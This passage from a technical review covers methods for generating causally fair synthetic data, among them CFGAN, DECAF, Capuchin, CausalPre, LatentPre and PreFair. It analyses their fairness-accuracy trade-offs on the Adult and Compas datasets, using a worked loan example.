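An analyst who generates records of people who don't exist can avoid claims about how a real person would have fared in another group. Zhang and colleagues generated such records from repaired probability tables, but these tables become too large when the data have many columns or continuous values. Neural networks can replace the tables, and the analyst can then remove an unfair influence by changing the input to one of the networks.

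Much of this work builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into records, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a record is real. If $D(x)$ is that estimate for a record $x$, and $G(z)$ is the record that the generator makes from noise $z$, training looks for

$$\min_G \max_D\; E[\ln D(x)] + E[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

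If training succeeds, the generated records closely resemble the real ones, including any discrimination in them.

### CFGAN: fairness as part of the training

*Achieving Causal Fairness through Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents CFGAN, which adds a second generator and a second discriminator. One generator imitates the real records. The other has the same parameters and receives the same noise, but simulates an intervention by setting everyone's sex first to male and then to female. One discriminator compares the generated records with real ones, and the other compares the outcomes under the two settings. Training therefore rewards data that look real and outcomes that don't depend on sex, and a weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two goals.

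On the Adult dataset, CFGAN reduced the total effect of sex on income from 19.4 points to 1.0. FairGAN, an earlier method that removes every association with sex, left 0.2 points but distorted the data almost three times as much as CFGAN did. Of the effect that passes through marital status, CFGAN left 0.3 points, while Zhang and colleagues' quadratic programme left 2.4 but distorted the data less. Classifiers trained on CFGAN's data lost at most about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

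One of the competing methods used only variables that sex doesn't influence. It removed the unfairness completely, but four kinds of classifier trained on its output were all 76.15% accurate. That is about what they would get by predicting a low income for everyone, and the same problem recurs in later work.

The drawback of CFGAN is that the analyst has to choose the fairness principle before training. Anyone who wants to apply a different principle has to train the networks again.

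### DECAF: one small generator per variable

Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *DECAF*, moved the repair to the point where the analyst draws the synthetic records. Their generator is a set of small networks, one for each variable, arranged like the causal graph. Each network receives only the variable's direct causes and its own noise:

$$\hat x_i = G_i(\widehat{pa}_i, z_i)$$

In the loan example, the first network generates an applicant's race from noise. The next two generate a postcode and an income from that race, and the last generates a loan decision from all three. A single discriminator classifies complete records as real or generated, so the networks train together on the unrepaired data.

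The trained generator reproduces the bank's discrimination. To cut a link, such as the one from race to loan, the analyst gives the loan network a surrogate value of race, chosen independently of the race generated for the synthetic applicant. The other networks still receive the generated race. The generator doesn't need retraining, so the same one can supply data under several fairness principles.

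### Which links to cut

Each principle translates into a rule about the outcome's neighbours in the graph, meaning its direct causes and direct consequences. The table shows what the rules remove in the loan example if income is admissible. It also gives the gap in approval rates that would remain if a bank trained a model on the synthetic data and applied it to real applicants, and how well that model would predict the bank's old decisions.

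| Principle | DECAF's rule | Links into the loan that it cuts | Gap, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | 26 | 0.79 |
| No direct effect | Cut any link between the protected attribute and the outcome | Race | 16 | 0.78 |
| Conditional fairness | Cut the outcome's link to every neighbour associated with the protected attribute among people with the same admissible attributes | Race, postcode | 8 | 0.72 |
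| Demographic parity | Cut the outcome's link to every neighbour associated with the protected attribute | Race, postcode, income | 0 | 0.50 |

The rule for direct effects also requires the analyst to cut one of the arrows into any variable that both the protected attribute and the outcome influence, such as a later credit score. This variable is a collider, so a model that uses the credit score could otherwise combine it with race to predict the decision.

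The rules for conditional fairness and demographic parity cut links at the outcome, such as the arrow from postcode to loan, rather than earlier links, such as the arrow from race to postcode. Cutting only the earlier arrow would leave the bank's preference for good postcodes in the synthetic data, and a model trained on that data would learn it. Since real applicants will still live where they live now, the model would go on approving more members of $c^+$.

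In the last row of the table, demographic parity removes every column that helps to predict the loan, because all of them are also associated with race, and the model does no better than chance. Part of the lower AUC in the other rows is harmless, since a fair model's predictions should differ from discriminatory decisions. But the model in the last row can't rank applicants, so it is no use to a lender.

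### Choosing the surrogate values

Van Breugel and colleagues describe two ways to choose a surrogate. The analyst can draw it at random from the whole population or give everyone the favoured value. In the loan example, the choice affects the synthetic approval rates.

| Links cut | Surrogates | $c^+$ approved | $c^-$ approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 44% | 57% |
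| Race | Drawn from population | 65% | 49% | 57% |
| Race | Everyone in $c^+$ | 70% | 54% | 62% |
| Race, postcode | Drawn from population | 61% | 53% | 57% |
| Race, postcode | Everyone in $c^+$ with a good postcode | 74% | 66% | 70% |

Both methods leave the same gap, but population draws spread the old preference over both groups, while favoured values extend it to everyone. With both links cut, favoured values raise the approval rate in $c^+$, because a fifth of its members really have a poor postcode. Drawing surrogate postcodes from $c^+$ alone would avoid that and reproduce the rule from the quadratic programme section that treats everyone as a member of $c^+$, with approval rates of 70% and 62%.

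Population draws keep the share of applicants who get a loan at 57% only because the bank's rule is a simple sum. If the bank instead gave a 20-point bonus to high earners in $c^+$, the repair would lower that share from 58% to 57%.

Surrogates can also produce combinations that hardly exist in the training data. In Adult, for example, if a husband's surrogate sex is female, the income network has to generate an income with almost no real records to constrain the result.

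### DECAF's own tests

In their first experiment, van Breugel and colleagues used the Adult dataset with the causal graph that Zhang and colleagues had found. They trained a classifier on each version of the data to predict high incomes, and measured its AUC and parity gap.

| Training data | AUC | Parity gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.807 | 18.0 |
| DECAF, no links cut | 0.781 | 19.8 |
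| DECAF, no direct effect | 0.765 | 5.4 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 3.9 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.1 |

On these figures, conditional fairness seems a good trade-off, since it removes four-fifths of the gap and lowers AUC by about one point. Demographic parity lowers AUC far more, as we would expect from the loan example.

In the second experiment, van Breugel and colleagues added discrimination to a dataset of credit applications. They changed outcomes for members of one ethnic group to refusals, with a probability that they varied. DECAF removed about as much unfairness as FairGAN, and classifiers trained on its data were more accurate. When no links were cut, unfairness grew with the added bias. This is a favourable test for DECAF, because the analyst knows exactly which link carries the discrimination.

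*DECAF* also includes tests with wrong arrows in the graph and with a variable missing. But van Breugel and colleagues chose added arrows that would not create new indirect bias, so the tests leave out damaging additions, such as a false arrow that makes the rules discard a useful and harmless column.

Omitting a true arrow can be worse for fairness. Suppose the loan graph lacks the arrow from race to postcode. The postcode network then receives no information about race, so good postcodes are equally common in both groups of synthetic applicants. The parity rule detects no association between race and postcode, so it keeps the link from postcode to loan. The synthetic records show equal approval rates, but a model trained on them would still approve real members of $c^+$ at a rate 8 points higher than the other group.

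A missing variable can lead the analyst to remove an influence they accept. If the bank's records lacked income, the direct link from race would also include income's 8 points, and cutting that link would remove them.

### Later tests of DECAF

Other researchers have had mixed results. *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF* reproduced most of the accuracy results on Adult. Its fairness results followed a broadly similar pattern, but the figures were not numerically comparable with the originals. It failed to reproduce the credit experiment. Neither outcome is conclusive, because the published code was incomplete and the replicators changed the credit experiment considerably. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2022 that criticised DECAF for doing little to reduce unfairness.

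*Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (Liu, Deho and colleagues, 2025) compared five generators on three education datasets and concluded that DECAF balanced privacy and fairness best, with fairness scored as the average of three measures. However, DECAF's data were the least useful on two of the three datasets.

| Dataset | Fairness, real data | Fairness, DECAF | AUC, real data | AUC, DECAF |
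|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese maths students, 395 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Open University students, 5,550 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| US law students, 21,792 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Only the law school result supports DECAF. On the first two datasets, the classifiers did no better than guessing, and guessing tends to be equally bad for everyone. Liu and colleagues used a software library's default settings and don't report which links they cut, so different settings might have given better data.

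### The same cuts in nine generators

DECAF's data also fall well short of what the best generators produce. In September 2026, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, tested whether the cuts work in other generators. They used nine, from three families:

- Three marginals-based generators (MST, PrivBayes and PrivSyn) count how often pairs of values occur together, add noise to the counts to protect privacy, and draw records that match them. Their graphs have links without directions.
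- Four causal GANs consist of DECAF, a version built on a newer GAN for tables called CTGAN, and a private variant of each.
- Two causal diffusion generators, one of them private, also have a small network for each column. Each network learns to remove noise from real values, and can then turn pure noise into new ones.

The GANs and diffusion generators use surrogates, based on a graph that Golob and colleagues drew by hand. A marginals-based generator has no network to feed a surrogate to, so it leaves out any pair of columns that would complete a forbidden path between the protected attribute and the outcome. PreFair had already done this for conditional fairness in MST.

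Golob and colleagues ran each generator on Adult and Compas, without cuts and with each of the three kinds of cut. They used three choices of protected and admissible attributes per dataset, five random seeds and, for the six private generators, three levels of privacy. That made 2,520 runs. After each run, they trained a classifier on the synthetic records and measured the parity gap in its predictions for real people. When there were several protected attributes, they used the largest gap.

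The table gives the averages for each family, with gaps in percentage points.

| Generators and cut | Adult gap | Adult AUC | Compas gap | Compas AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marginals-based**, no cut | 21.0 | 0.794 | 23.4 | 0.662 |
| No direct effect | 19.2 | 0.795 | 19.2 | 0.666 |
| Conditional fairness | 12.5 | 0.737 | 17.8 | 0.644 |
| Demographic parity | 10.3 | 0.640 | 16.8 | 0.626 |
| **Causal GAN**, no cut | 16.4 | 0.770 | 25.4 | 0.653 |
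| No direct effect | 14.4 | 0.762 | 21.6 | 0.649 |
| Conditional fairness | 3.6 | 0.612 | 21.9 | 0.620 |
| Demographic parity | 1.8 | 0.535 | 16.0 | 0.554 |
| **Causal diffusion**, no cut | 15.9 | 0.805 | 21.8 | 0.647 |
| No direct effect | 15.9 | 0.805 | 15.6 | 0.633 |
| Conditional fairness | 3.9 | 0.622 | 15.9 | 0.601 |
| Demographic parity | 2.5 | 0.493 | 13.7 | 0.515 |

The cuts carry over to other generators, and demographic parity always leaves the smallest gap. Golob and colleagues expected conditional fairness to come next and the direct cut last. They say this held in five of the six combinations of generator family and dataset, but their table shows it in four. The two exceptions are on Compas, where the direct cut did slightly better than conditional fairness in both the GANs and the diffusion generators.

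The Adult results also cast doubt on DECAF's original figures. Van Breugel and colleagues reported that cutting the direct link alone reduced the gap to 5.4 points, but here the causal GANs still had a gap of 14.4. The larger figure agrees better with Zhang and colleagues, who found a direct effect of 2.5 points on Adult and a much larger effect through marital status.

### Fairness from a useless predictor

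Golob and colleagues conclude that causal diffusion produces the fairest data. On Adult, its parity cut left a gap of only 2.5 points between men and women, but the classifier's AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.493, which is no better than chance. The gap is small because the classifier can no longer predict who has a high income.

They left out runs in which the data generated without cuts gave an AUC of 0.6 or less, so that a failed generator would not count as fair. But they did not apply the same test after the cuts, and the parity cut pushed both the GANs and the diffusion generators below 0.6 on both datasets.

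Their summary, an average AUC drop of about 0.07 to 0.15, also understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. On Adult, conditional fairness removed 76% of the gap and 60% of the AUC above chance in the diffusion generators, and 78% and 59% in the GANs. The marginals-based generators lost only 19% of the AUC above chance, but they removed only 41% of the gap.

In Compas, the parity cut in the diffusion generators gave an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance, and still left a gap of 13.7 points. The result probably differs from Adult because of how common the outcomes are in each dataset. About three-quarters of people in Adult have low incomes, so a classifier without useful information can predict a low income for nearly everyone, which leaves hardly any gap. Outcomes in Compas are almost evenly split, so such a classifier fits accidental patterns in the synthetic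 data, and these can affect one group more than another.

The marginals-based generators probably keep more of both the gap and the AUC because they can break a path from race through postcode to loan by ignoring the association between race and postcode. The synthetic data then look fair, but the classifier still learns to use postcode, and real people's postcodes still differ by race.

Golob and colleagues also describe the parity cut more narrowly than DECAF's rule, as removing every directed path from the protected attribute to the outcome. DECAF's rule also covers associations that are not effects of the protected attribute. In the earlier version of the loan example, members of $c^+$ are older for reasons other than race, and the bank prefers older applicants. No directed path runs from race through age to the loan, so cutting directed paths would leave a gap of 2 points. DECAF's rule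 would also cut the link from age to the loan, which closes the gap but loses another useful column.

### The cost of each link

Golob and colleagues divided the effects of the conditional-fairness cut by the number of links it removed, so that they could compare the two kinds of graph. On Adult, the cut removed an average of 4.0 links for the GANs and diffusion generators and 2.8 for the marginals-based ones.

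| Per link cut | Adult, causal graph | Adult, marginals-based | Compas, causal graph | Compas, marginals-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap removed, points | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| AUC lost | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Cutting a link in a causal graph removed about as much unfairness as cutting one in a marginals-based generator, but it lowered AUC roughly two and a half times as much. Golob and colleagues attribute this to surrogates, which make a trained network handle unfamiliar combinations. A marginals-based generator doesn't have to extrapolate because it never learns the association.

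The cuts barely changed how closely the synthetic data matched the real data. Golob and colleagues measured this by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, averaged over pairs of columns. The parity cut changed this average by 0.004. But in a table with 15 columns, only 14 of the 105 pairs include the outcome, so data can match the original closely on average even after losing every relationship between the outcome and the other columns, which is what a lender or employer wants to learn. An analyst should check accuracy on the outcome separately.

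The choice of generator mattered far more. Without cuts, the distance from the real Adult data was 0.597 for DECAF, 0.103 for causal diffusion and 0.047 for MST.

Tables can also be generated with language models. *FairCauseSyn* (Nagesh, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) does this and reports a 70% reduction in bias, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used records of 299 heart failure patients and gave no accuracy figures. The direct effect of sex on death was −4.8 points in the real data and −4.3 in the synthetic data. The 70% refers to the effect shrinking from −0.7 to −0.2 points after they also applied fair data adaptation, and the second figure has a standard deviation of 0.3.

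### Adding differential privacy

Synthetic records can still reveal things about the real people behind them. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding noise, so that no single person's record has much influence on the result. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one person's record, a generator $M$ satisfies it when

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible results. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one person's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, and with $\varepsilon = 1000$ there is practically no protection.

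Cutting links doesn't weaken this guarantee. Surrogates only change how the analyst uses a generator that is already private, and a marginals-based generator makes fewer measurements of the real data when links are cut.

Golob and colleagues found little sign that noise made the cuts less effective, although this was a risk because noise distorts small groups most. Across all three levels of privacy, the average gap for the six private generators was 9 to 13 points after the conditional-fairness cut and 8 to 12 after the parity cut.

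However, the private version of DECAF was unusable because it gave every synthetic person the same outcome in 168 of its 360 runs. This happened in only one of 360 runs with the private CTGAN version and in none with private diffusion, so the problem comes from combining privacy noise with DECAF's type of discriminator rather than from private causal generation in general.

### Cutting links or correcting predictions later

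Someone who trains a model on synthetic data can also correct for unfairness after the data is generated. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested such corrections on four datasets with differentially private synthetic data. Some corrections reweight or alter the records, some constrain the model's training, and others adjust its predictions. Adjusting the predictions gave the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy.

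Golob and colleagues added their three cuts to the same benchmark, using MST as the generator. The table shows the parity gaps, in points, for the cuts and some of the corrections.

| Method | Adult, $\varepsilon=1$ | Adult, $\varepsilon=10$ | Compas, $\varepsilon=1$ | Compas, $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Reweighing the records | 8.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
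| Constraining the training (exponentiated gradient) | 4.7 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Adjusting predictions to equalise error rates | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Cut for no direct effect | 7.3 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 15.5 |
| Cut for conditional fairness | 1.5 | 2.9 | 11.1 | 15.5 |
| Cut for demographic parity | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 14.8 |

On Adult, the parity cut did about as well as the best correction. On Compas, adjusting the predictions worked much better. But almost every method, including no correction at all, had an accuracy within a percentage point of that of always predicting the more common outcome. The benchmark therefore can't show which method would give a lender a more useful model.

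Golob and colleagues argue for cutting links mainly because the repair is then built into the data. A statistical agency that publishes a table will never meet most of its users, who may skip a correction they have to apply themselves. Equalising error rates also requires the protected attribute of every new applicant, which a lender may not have or may not be allowed to use.

On the other hand, the publisher has to make every choice in advance, for all users. The cuts protect only the outcome the publisher had in mind. If an employer used the bank's repaired records to predict income instead of loan approval, the arrow from race to income would still be there. And a user who thinks the publisher cut too much can't recover the lost information, whereas someone who corrects predictions can adjust the correction later.

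## Repairing data without a complete causal graph

The quadratic programme and DECAF both start from a causal graph, which analysts may be unable to agree on. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) introduced a repair for which the user instead lists the protected attribute, the outcome and the admissible attributes. Every other column counts as inadmissible, even if the user doesn't think it passes on discrimination.

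### Interventional and justifiable fairness

Take any set $K$ of attributes other than the protected attribute and the outcome. A predictor is $K$-fair if the protected attribute has no effect on its predictions once we set the attributes in $K$ to fixed values $k$:

$$P(\hat y \mid do(c^+), do(k)) = P(\hat y \mid do(c^-), do(k)) \quad \text{for every } k$$

Interventional fairness requires this for every possible set $K$, including the empty one, so it detects discrimination that cancels out overall. In an example from Salimi and colleagues, one department admits only qualified men and another only qualified women. If half of each sex is qualified and applicants choose a department at random, the college admits a quarter of each sex. (The paper prints a half, but its assumptions give a quarter.) Sex has no effect on the overall admission rate, yet each department excludes one sex.

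In the loan example, interventional fairness would also forbid the effect of race through income. Justifiable fairness is a weaker version for users who accept some effects. It requires $K$-fairness only for sets that contain all the admissible attributes. If income is admissible, these sets are income alone and income with postcode. Race must then have no effect on lending, directly or through postcode, when income is fixed, and no direct effect when both income and postcode are fixed.

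A predictor is justifiably fair if every directed path from the protected attribute to the prediction passes through an admissible attribute. This is the sceptic's rule from the section on unfair influences.

### The condition on the training data

Without a graph, the user can't check the paths. Salimi and colleagues therefore derive a condition that the user can check in the data. With $r$ for the admissible attributes and $x$ for the inadmissible ones, it is

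$$P(y \mid c, x, r) = P(y \mid r)$$

Among people with the same admissible attributes, the outcome must be independent of everything else in the table. If income is the only admissible attribute, race and postcode then add no information about the outcome, so the predictions of a model that learns the outcome rates accurately depend on income alone.

In the loan example, the simplest repair gives every high earner the average approval rate for high earners, 79%, and every low earner the average for low earners, 35%. The gap between the racial groups falls from 26 points to 8.7. The path through income accounts for 8 of those points, and the other 0.7 is left over from the bank's old preferences, which benefited high earners more often. An analyst with a causal graph could remove this remainder by averaging over the same mix of races and postcodes at both income levels.

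The table shows a repair of nine high earners' records. It leaves out race to stay small.

| Postcode | Decision | Records before | Records after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Approved | 4 | 4 |
| Good | Refused | 2 | 2 |
| Poor | Approved | 1 | 2 |
| Poor | Refused | 2 | 1 |

At first, the bank approves two-thirds of applicants with a good postcode and one-third of those with a poor one. Inserting one approval and deleting one refusal makes both rates two-thirds. Using only insertions, or only deletions, would require three changes. The user then repairs the low earners' records separately in the same way.

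### Repair as a database problem

Database researchers have long studied how to make a table obey a rule with as few changes as possible. Salimi and colleagues use a rule called a multivalued dependency. Suppose two applicants have the same income, but one has a good postcode and was approved, while the other has a poor postcode and was refused. The table must then also contain a record with that income, a good postcode and a refusal, and another with that income, a poor postcode and an approval.

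This rule ignores how often each record occurs, so they number the copies of each record and include the numbers in the rule. They then use a MaxSAT solver, a program that chooses which statements in a large set to make true. Each statement has the form "this record is in the table". The solver must satisfy the rule while keeping as many of the original records, and adding as few new ones, as possible.

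Salimi and colleagues present the result as the smallest possible repair, but the numbering makes the rule stricter than independence. The nine repaired records above are already independent, but they break the numbered rule because it also requires matching combinations to have matching numbers of copies. The solver could therefore change data that were already fair.

Their other approach works on a grid of counts for each income level, with postcodes as rows and decisions as columns. Postcode and decision are independent exactly when the rows are multiples of each other, so the approach uses matrix factorisation to find a nearby grid with this property. The simplest version, independent coupling, fills each cell with its row total times its column total, divided by the number of records. For the nine original records, this gives $6 \times 5 / 9 \approx 3.3$ approvals in good postcodes and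 $3 \times 5 / 9 \approx 1.7$ in poor ones, an approval rate of 56% in both.

### Capuchin on Adult and Compas

For the Adult dataset, Salimi and colleagues treated marital status as inadmissible and attributes such as education, occupation and working hours as admissible. They repaired only the training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. A partial MaxSAT repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by about 1%. The slowest repair of the 48,000 records took 40 seconds.

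Their measure compares people with the same admissible attributes and divides one group's odds of a positive prediction by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. They also applied it to the risk scores in Compas. Compared with black defendants who had similar convictions and charges, white defendants had 0.3 to 0.5 times the odds of a high score and 0.7 to 0.9 times the recorded odds of reoffending. The scores exaggerated the recorded difference by a factor of about two.

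Two older methods that aim for demographic parity evened out the overall rates in Compas but created new differences between people with the same convictions and charges. Some of those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Models trained on the repaired Adult data were more accurate than models trained without sex and marital status. Salimi and colleagues attribute this to enforcing independence only approximately. After an exact repair, those two columns would add nothing to predictions of this outcome, so for that purpose the repair would be no better than deleting them. However, it would let a publisher release the whole table, including columns that other users need.

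### CausalPre: estimating the fair distribution directly

A repair can satisfy the independence condition and still damage other relationships. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, give the example of an employer who prefers male applicants for manual work, regardless of their strength. A repair might change the records until every woman is weak and every man is strong. Hiring would then depend on strength alone, but the data would no longer describe real applicants.

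CausalPre keeps the distribution of all the other columns and replaces only the rule for the outcome:

$$P'(v) = P(c, x, r, w)\,P(y \mid r, w)$$

Here $w$ stands for a new category, additional attributes. The protected attribute does not influence these, so they may affect the outcome freely. The loan example has no additional attributes, and the new rule is again 79% for high earners and 35% for low earners.

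The difficulty is estimating the first factor. Twenty columns with ten values each have $10^{20}$ possible combinations. CausalPre therefore puts strongly associated columns into small overlapping groups. With six columns, for instance, it might use

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_6) \approx P(v_1, v_2)\,P(v_3, v_4 \mid v_1)\,P(v_5, v_6 \mid v_4)$$

The method draws new records one group at a time and adds the outcome last, using the admissible and additional attributes most strongly associated with the outcome.

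CausalPre measures only associations and never determines the direction of causation, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as inferring causally fair relationships from the data. The user supplies the causal information by sorting the columns. The guarantee also assumes faithfulness, an accurate downstream model and no causal path from the protected attribute to any additional attribute.

CausalPre improves on Capuchin mainly in scale. On a US census dataset with 196,130 records and 28 columns, CausalPre finished within two minutes, while Capuchin's MaxSAT method had not finished after eight hours on 32 parallel threads. On simulated tables with 60 million records, Capuchin's matrix factorisation ran out of memory at 20 columns, but CausalPre handled 70.

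The gain in accuracy was smaller. On Adult, models trained on CausalPre's data had an AUC 1.67% higher on average than models trained on data repaired by matrix factorisation, with similar or better fairness. CausalPre also distorted the data less than half as much, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. On the census data, it reduced discrimination by 59% to 77%, depending on the type of model, and lowered AUC by less than 0.7%.

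### When useful attributes are missing or ambiguous

Postcodes reflect segregation, but they can also show that a town's only large factory is about to close. A cautious user who labels postcode inadmissible loses both kinds of information. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, try to keep the second kind with LatentPre, a method that adds an unrecorded attribute, such as the state of the local economy. This attribute influences both the inadmissible attributes and the outcome but is independent of race.

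LatentPre estimates this attribute by expectation-maximisation. It starts with random probability tables, uses them to calculate how likely each state of the hidden attribute is for each person, recalculates the tables from those probabilities, and repeats until the tables converge. A unique solution requires three separate indicators of the hidden attribute. The outcome is one, and LatentPre splits the relevant inadmissible attributes into two groups to provide the others, removing any links between the groups. It then generates new records and deletes the hidden attribute.

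To test LatentPre, Zheng and colleagues selected one useful attribute each from the Adult and Compas datasets and six from the census data, then either relabelled them as inadmissible or deleted them.

| Dataset | Discrimination removed, relabelled | AUC lost, relabelled | Discrimination removed, deleted | AUC lost, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Compas | 46% | 0.5% | 50% | 0.3% |
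| Census | 77% | 4.2% | 83% | 2.6% |

These results are good, but the hidden attribute undermines the fairness guarantee. The guarantee relies on the claim that a model will be justifiably fair if, in its training data, race influences the outcome only through admissible attributes. This can fail when a hidden common cause influences both an inadmissible attribute and the outcome.

Suppose all applicants have the same income, and half of each racial group lives where the local economy is strong.

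| | Strong economy | Weak economy |
|---|---|---|
| $c^+$ with a good postcode | 100% | 60% |
| $c^-$ with a good postcode | 60% | 20% |
| Borrowers who repay, both groups | 80% | 40% |

Race has no effect on repayment, and 60% of each group repays. But a model whose only input is postcode will use it as a proxy for the state of the economy, so race affects the model's predictions through postcode. The model predicts repayment with probability 67% for a good postcode and 50% for a poor one, which averages 63% for $c^+$ and 57% for $c^-$.

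Giving the model the race column closes the average gap, but makes it treat people with the same postcode differently. It predicts 65% for members of $c^+$ with a good postcode and 70% for members of $c^-$, because a good postcode is stronger evidence of a good economy in $c^-$. For poor postcodes, the predictions are 40% and 53%. The model is therefore not justifiably fair with or without the race column.

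LatentPre is designed to produce data with this structure. Its tests would miss the differences within postcodes because the fairness measure compares people matched only on their admissible attributes. Capuchin's condition avoids this problem by requiring repayment to be independent of postcode, but that discards the information about the economy.

Zheng and colleagues also checked that the estimated hidden attribute was independent of race and sex. They had built this independence into the model, so the check shows that the fitting worked as intended, but a real local economy may well differ between racial groups.

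### PreFair: restricting the links in a private generator

*PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala, 2022) built justifiable fairness into a differentially private generator of synthetic data. Ghahramanpour and Milani (2026) explain how PreFair modifies MST, one of the marginals-based generators from the previous section, in *Structure Selection for Fairness-Constrained Differentially Private Data Synthesis*. MST connects the columns in a tree, favouring strongly associated pairs and skipping any link that would close a loop. It measures only the linked pairs, so a table with $d$ columns needs $d-1$ pairwise measurements.

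PreFair allows only trees in which every path from the protected attribute to the outcome passes through an admissible attribute. The table shows the effect of this restriction on the loan example without privacy noise. Association here is the share of applicants with both features (such as $c^+$ and a good postcode) minus the share expected if they were independent.

| Pair | Association, points | MST | With PreFair's restriction |
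|---|---|---|---|
| Income and loan | 10.9 | Link | Link |
| Race and postcode | 10.0 | Link | Link |
| Postcode and loan | 6.6 | Link | Forbidden |
| Race and loan | 6.5 | Loop | Forbidden |
| Race and income | 5.0 | Loop | Link |
| Postcode and income | 2.0 | Loop | Loop |

MST connects race to the loan through postcode, while the restricted tree connects them through income. The restricted tree's synthetic data again has approval rates of 79% for high earners and 35% for low earners.

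The choice of links could itself reveal something about individuals, so a private generator makes it partly at random. It picks each link with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\varepsilon' q}{2\Delta}\right)$$

where $q$ is a score for the pair's association, $\Delta$ is the most that one person's record can change that score, and $\varepsilon'$ is the privacy allowance for each choice.

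PreFair rules out certain links before it builds the tree, which can exclude better trees that are also fair. Ghahramanpour and Milani's method, PrivCI, instead checks at every step which of the remaining links would connect the protected attribute to the outcome without an admissible attribute in between. Models trained on PrivCI's data had AUCs 0.04 to 0.10 higher than those trained on PreFair's data on four of five datasets, with no difference on the fifth, Adult. Differences in error rates between groups fell significantly on only two datasets.

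Part of PrivCI's higher AUC may come from its weaker condition. It can link an inadmissible attribute to the outcome as long as the protected attribute is not connected to that inadmissible attribute. In the Compas test, for example, it could link the number of prior offences to reoffending, although the number of prior offences was inadmissible. Similarly, if noise led PrivCI to link postcode and loan first, it could not then link race and postcode, but a model trained on the synthetic data would still use postcode. This probably also happened with the marginals-based generators in the previous section.

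### What the admissible list assumes

These methods save work because, in a table with 15 columns, the user labels 13 attributes instead of considering 105 pairs, and can ignore arrows between admissible attributes. But the labels contain causal claims as well as moral ones. Calling an attribute additional implies that race does not influence it, and calling one admissible means accepting its whole association with the outcome, which is reasonable only if that association reflects the attribute's own influence.

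Hidden common causes can make this second assumption false. Salimi and colleagues assume that the data include every relevant variable, and one of their own examples shows what happens otherwise. A college admits all qualified applicants and nobody else. Half of each sex is qualified, but qualifications also influence which department people apply to, and do so differently for women and men. With 100 applicants of each sex, the admissions are:

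| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 10 |
| B | 10 of 50 | 40 of 90 |
| Both | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Suppose the records don't include qualifications, and the user labels department admissible. Men then seem to have an advantage in both departments. Independent coupling gives women and men the same admission rate within each department, 83% in A and 36% in B. Since far more women apply to A, the repaired data admit 60% of women and 40% of men. The college ignored sex, but the repair has created a gap of 19 points (before rounding) in its records.

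A model trained on the repaired data would still meet the formal guarantee of justifiable fairness, because it would use only department, which is admissible. But the data no longer resemble what Salimi and colleagues call a "sample from a hypothetical fair world".

Recording qualifications would not be enough to prevent this. Capuchin treats every unlisted column as inadmissible, so it would remove the influence of qualifications unless the user listed them as admissible. To know that they should be listed, the user has to work out what influences both department choice and admission, which is much of the work of drawing a causal graph.

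## Checking a repaired dataset before it is used

The college in the last example treated women and men alike, but its repaired records favoured women by 19 points even though they met the formal fairness condition. An analyst who trained a model on those records and tested it on real applicants would have seen the gap.

### Distributional fairness

*DECAF* defines what repaired data have to achieve. Call the repaired distribution $P'$ and the population on which someone will use the model $P$. The repaired distribution is fair if the best predictor that anyone could train on $P'$ satisfies the chosen fairness principle when applied to people from $P$. For demographic parity, this means

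$$\sum_x P(x \mid c^+)\,P'(y \mid x) = \sum_x P(x \mid c^-)\,P'(y \mid x)$$

The approval rates come from the repaired data, but the applicants come from the real population.

A test on the repaired data alone would be too easy to pass. If an analyst shuffled the race column of the bank's records, both groups would show an approval rate of 57%. But a model trained on those records would give real applicants the same unequal predictions as one trained without the race column, 66% for $c^+$ and 48% for $c^-$.

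Less crude repairs can fail in the same way. Suppose the analyst accepts the effect of race through income but wants to remove the direct effect and the effect through postcode. To remove the direct effect, the analyst replaces the bank's 10-point bonus for $c^+$ with 5 points for everyone. To remove the effect through postcode, the analyst can either give both groups the same mix of postcodes (60% good) and keep the bank's 20-point weight on postcode, or leave the postcodes alone and replace that weight with the average of 12 points for everyone.

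| Repair | Repaired data, $c^+$ and $c^-$ | Gap, points | Real applicants, $c^+$ and $c^-$ | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalise postcodes | 61% and 53% | 8 | 65% and 49% | 16 |
| Cut the lender's use of postcode | 61% and 53% | 8 | 61% and 53% | 8 |

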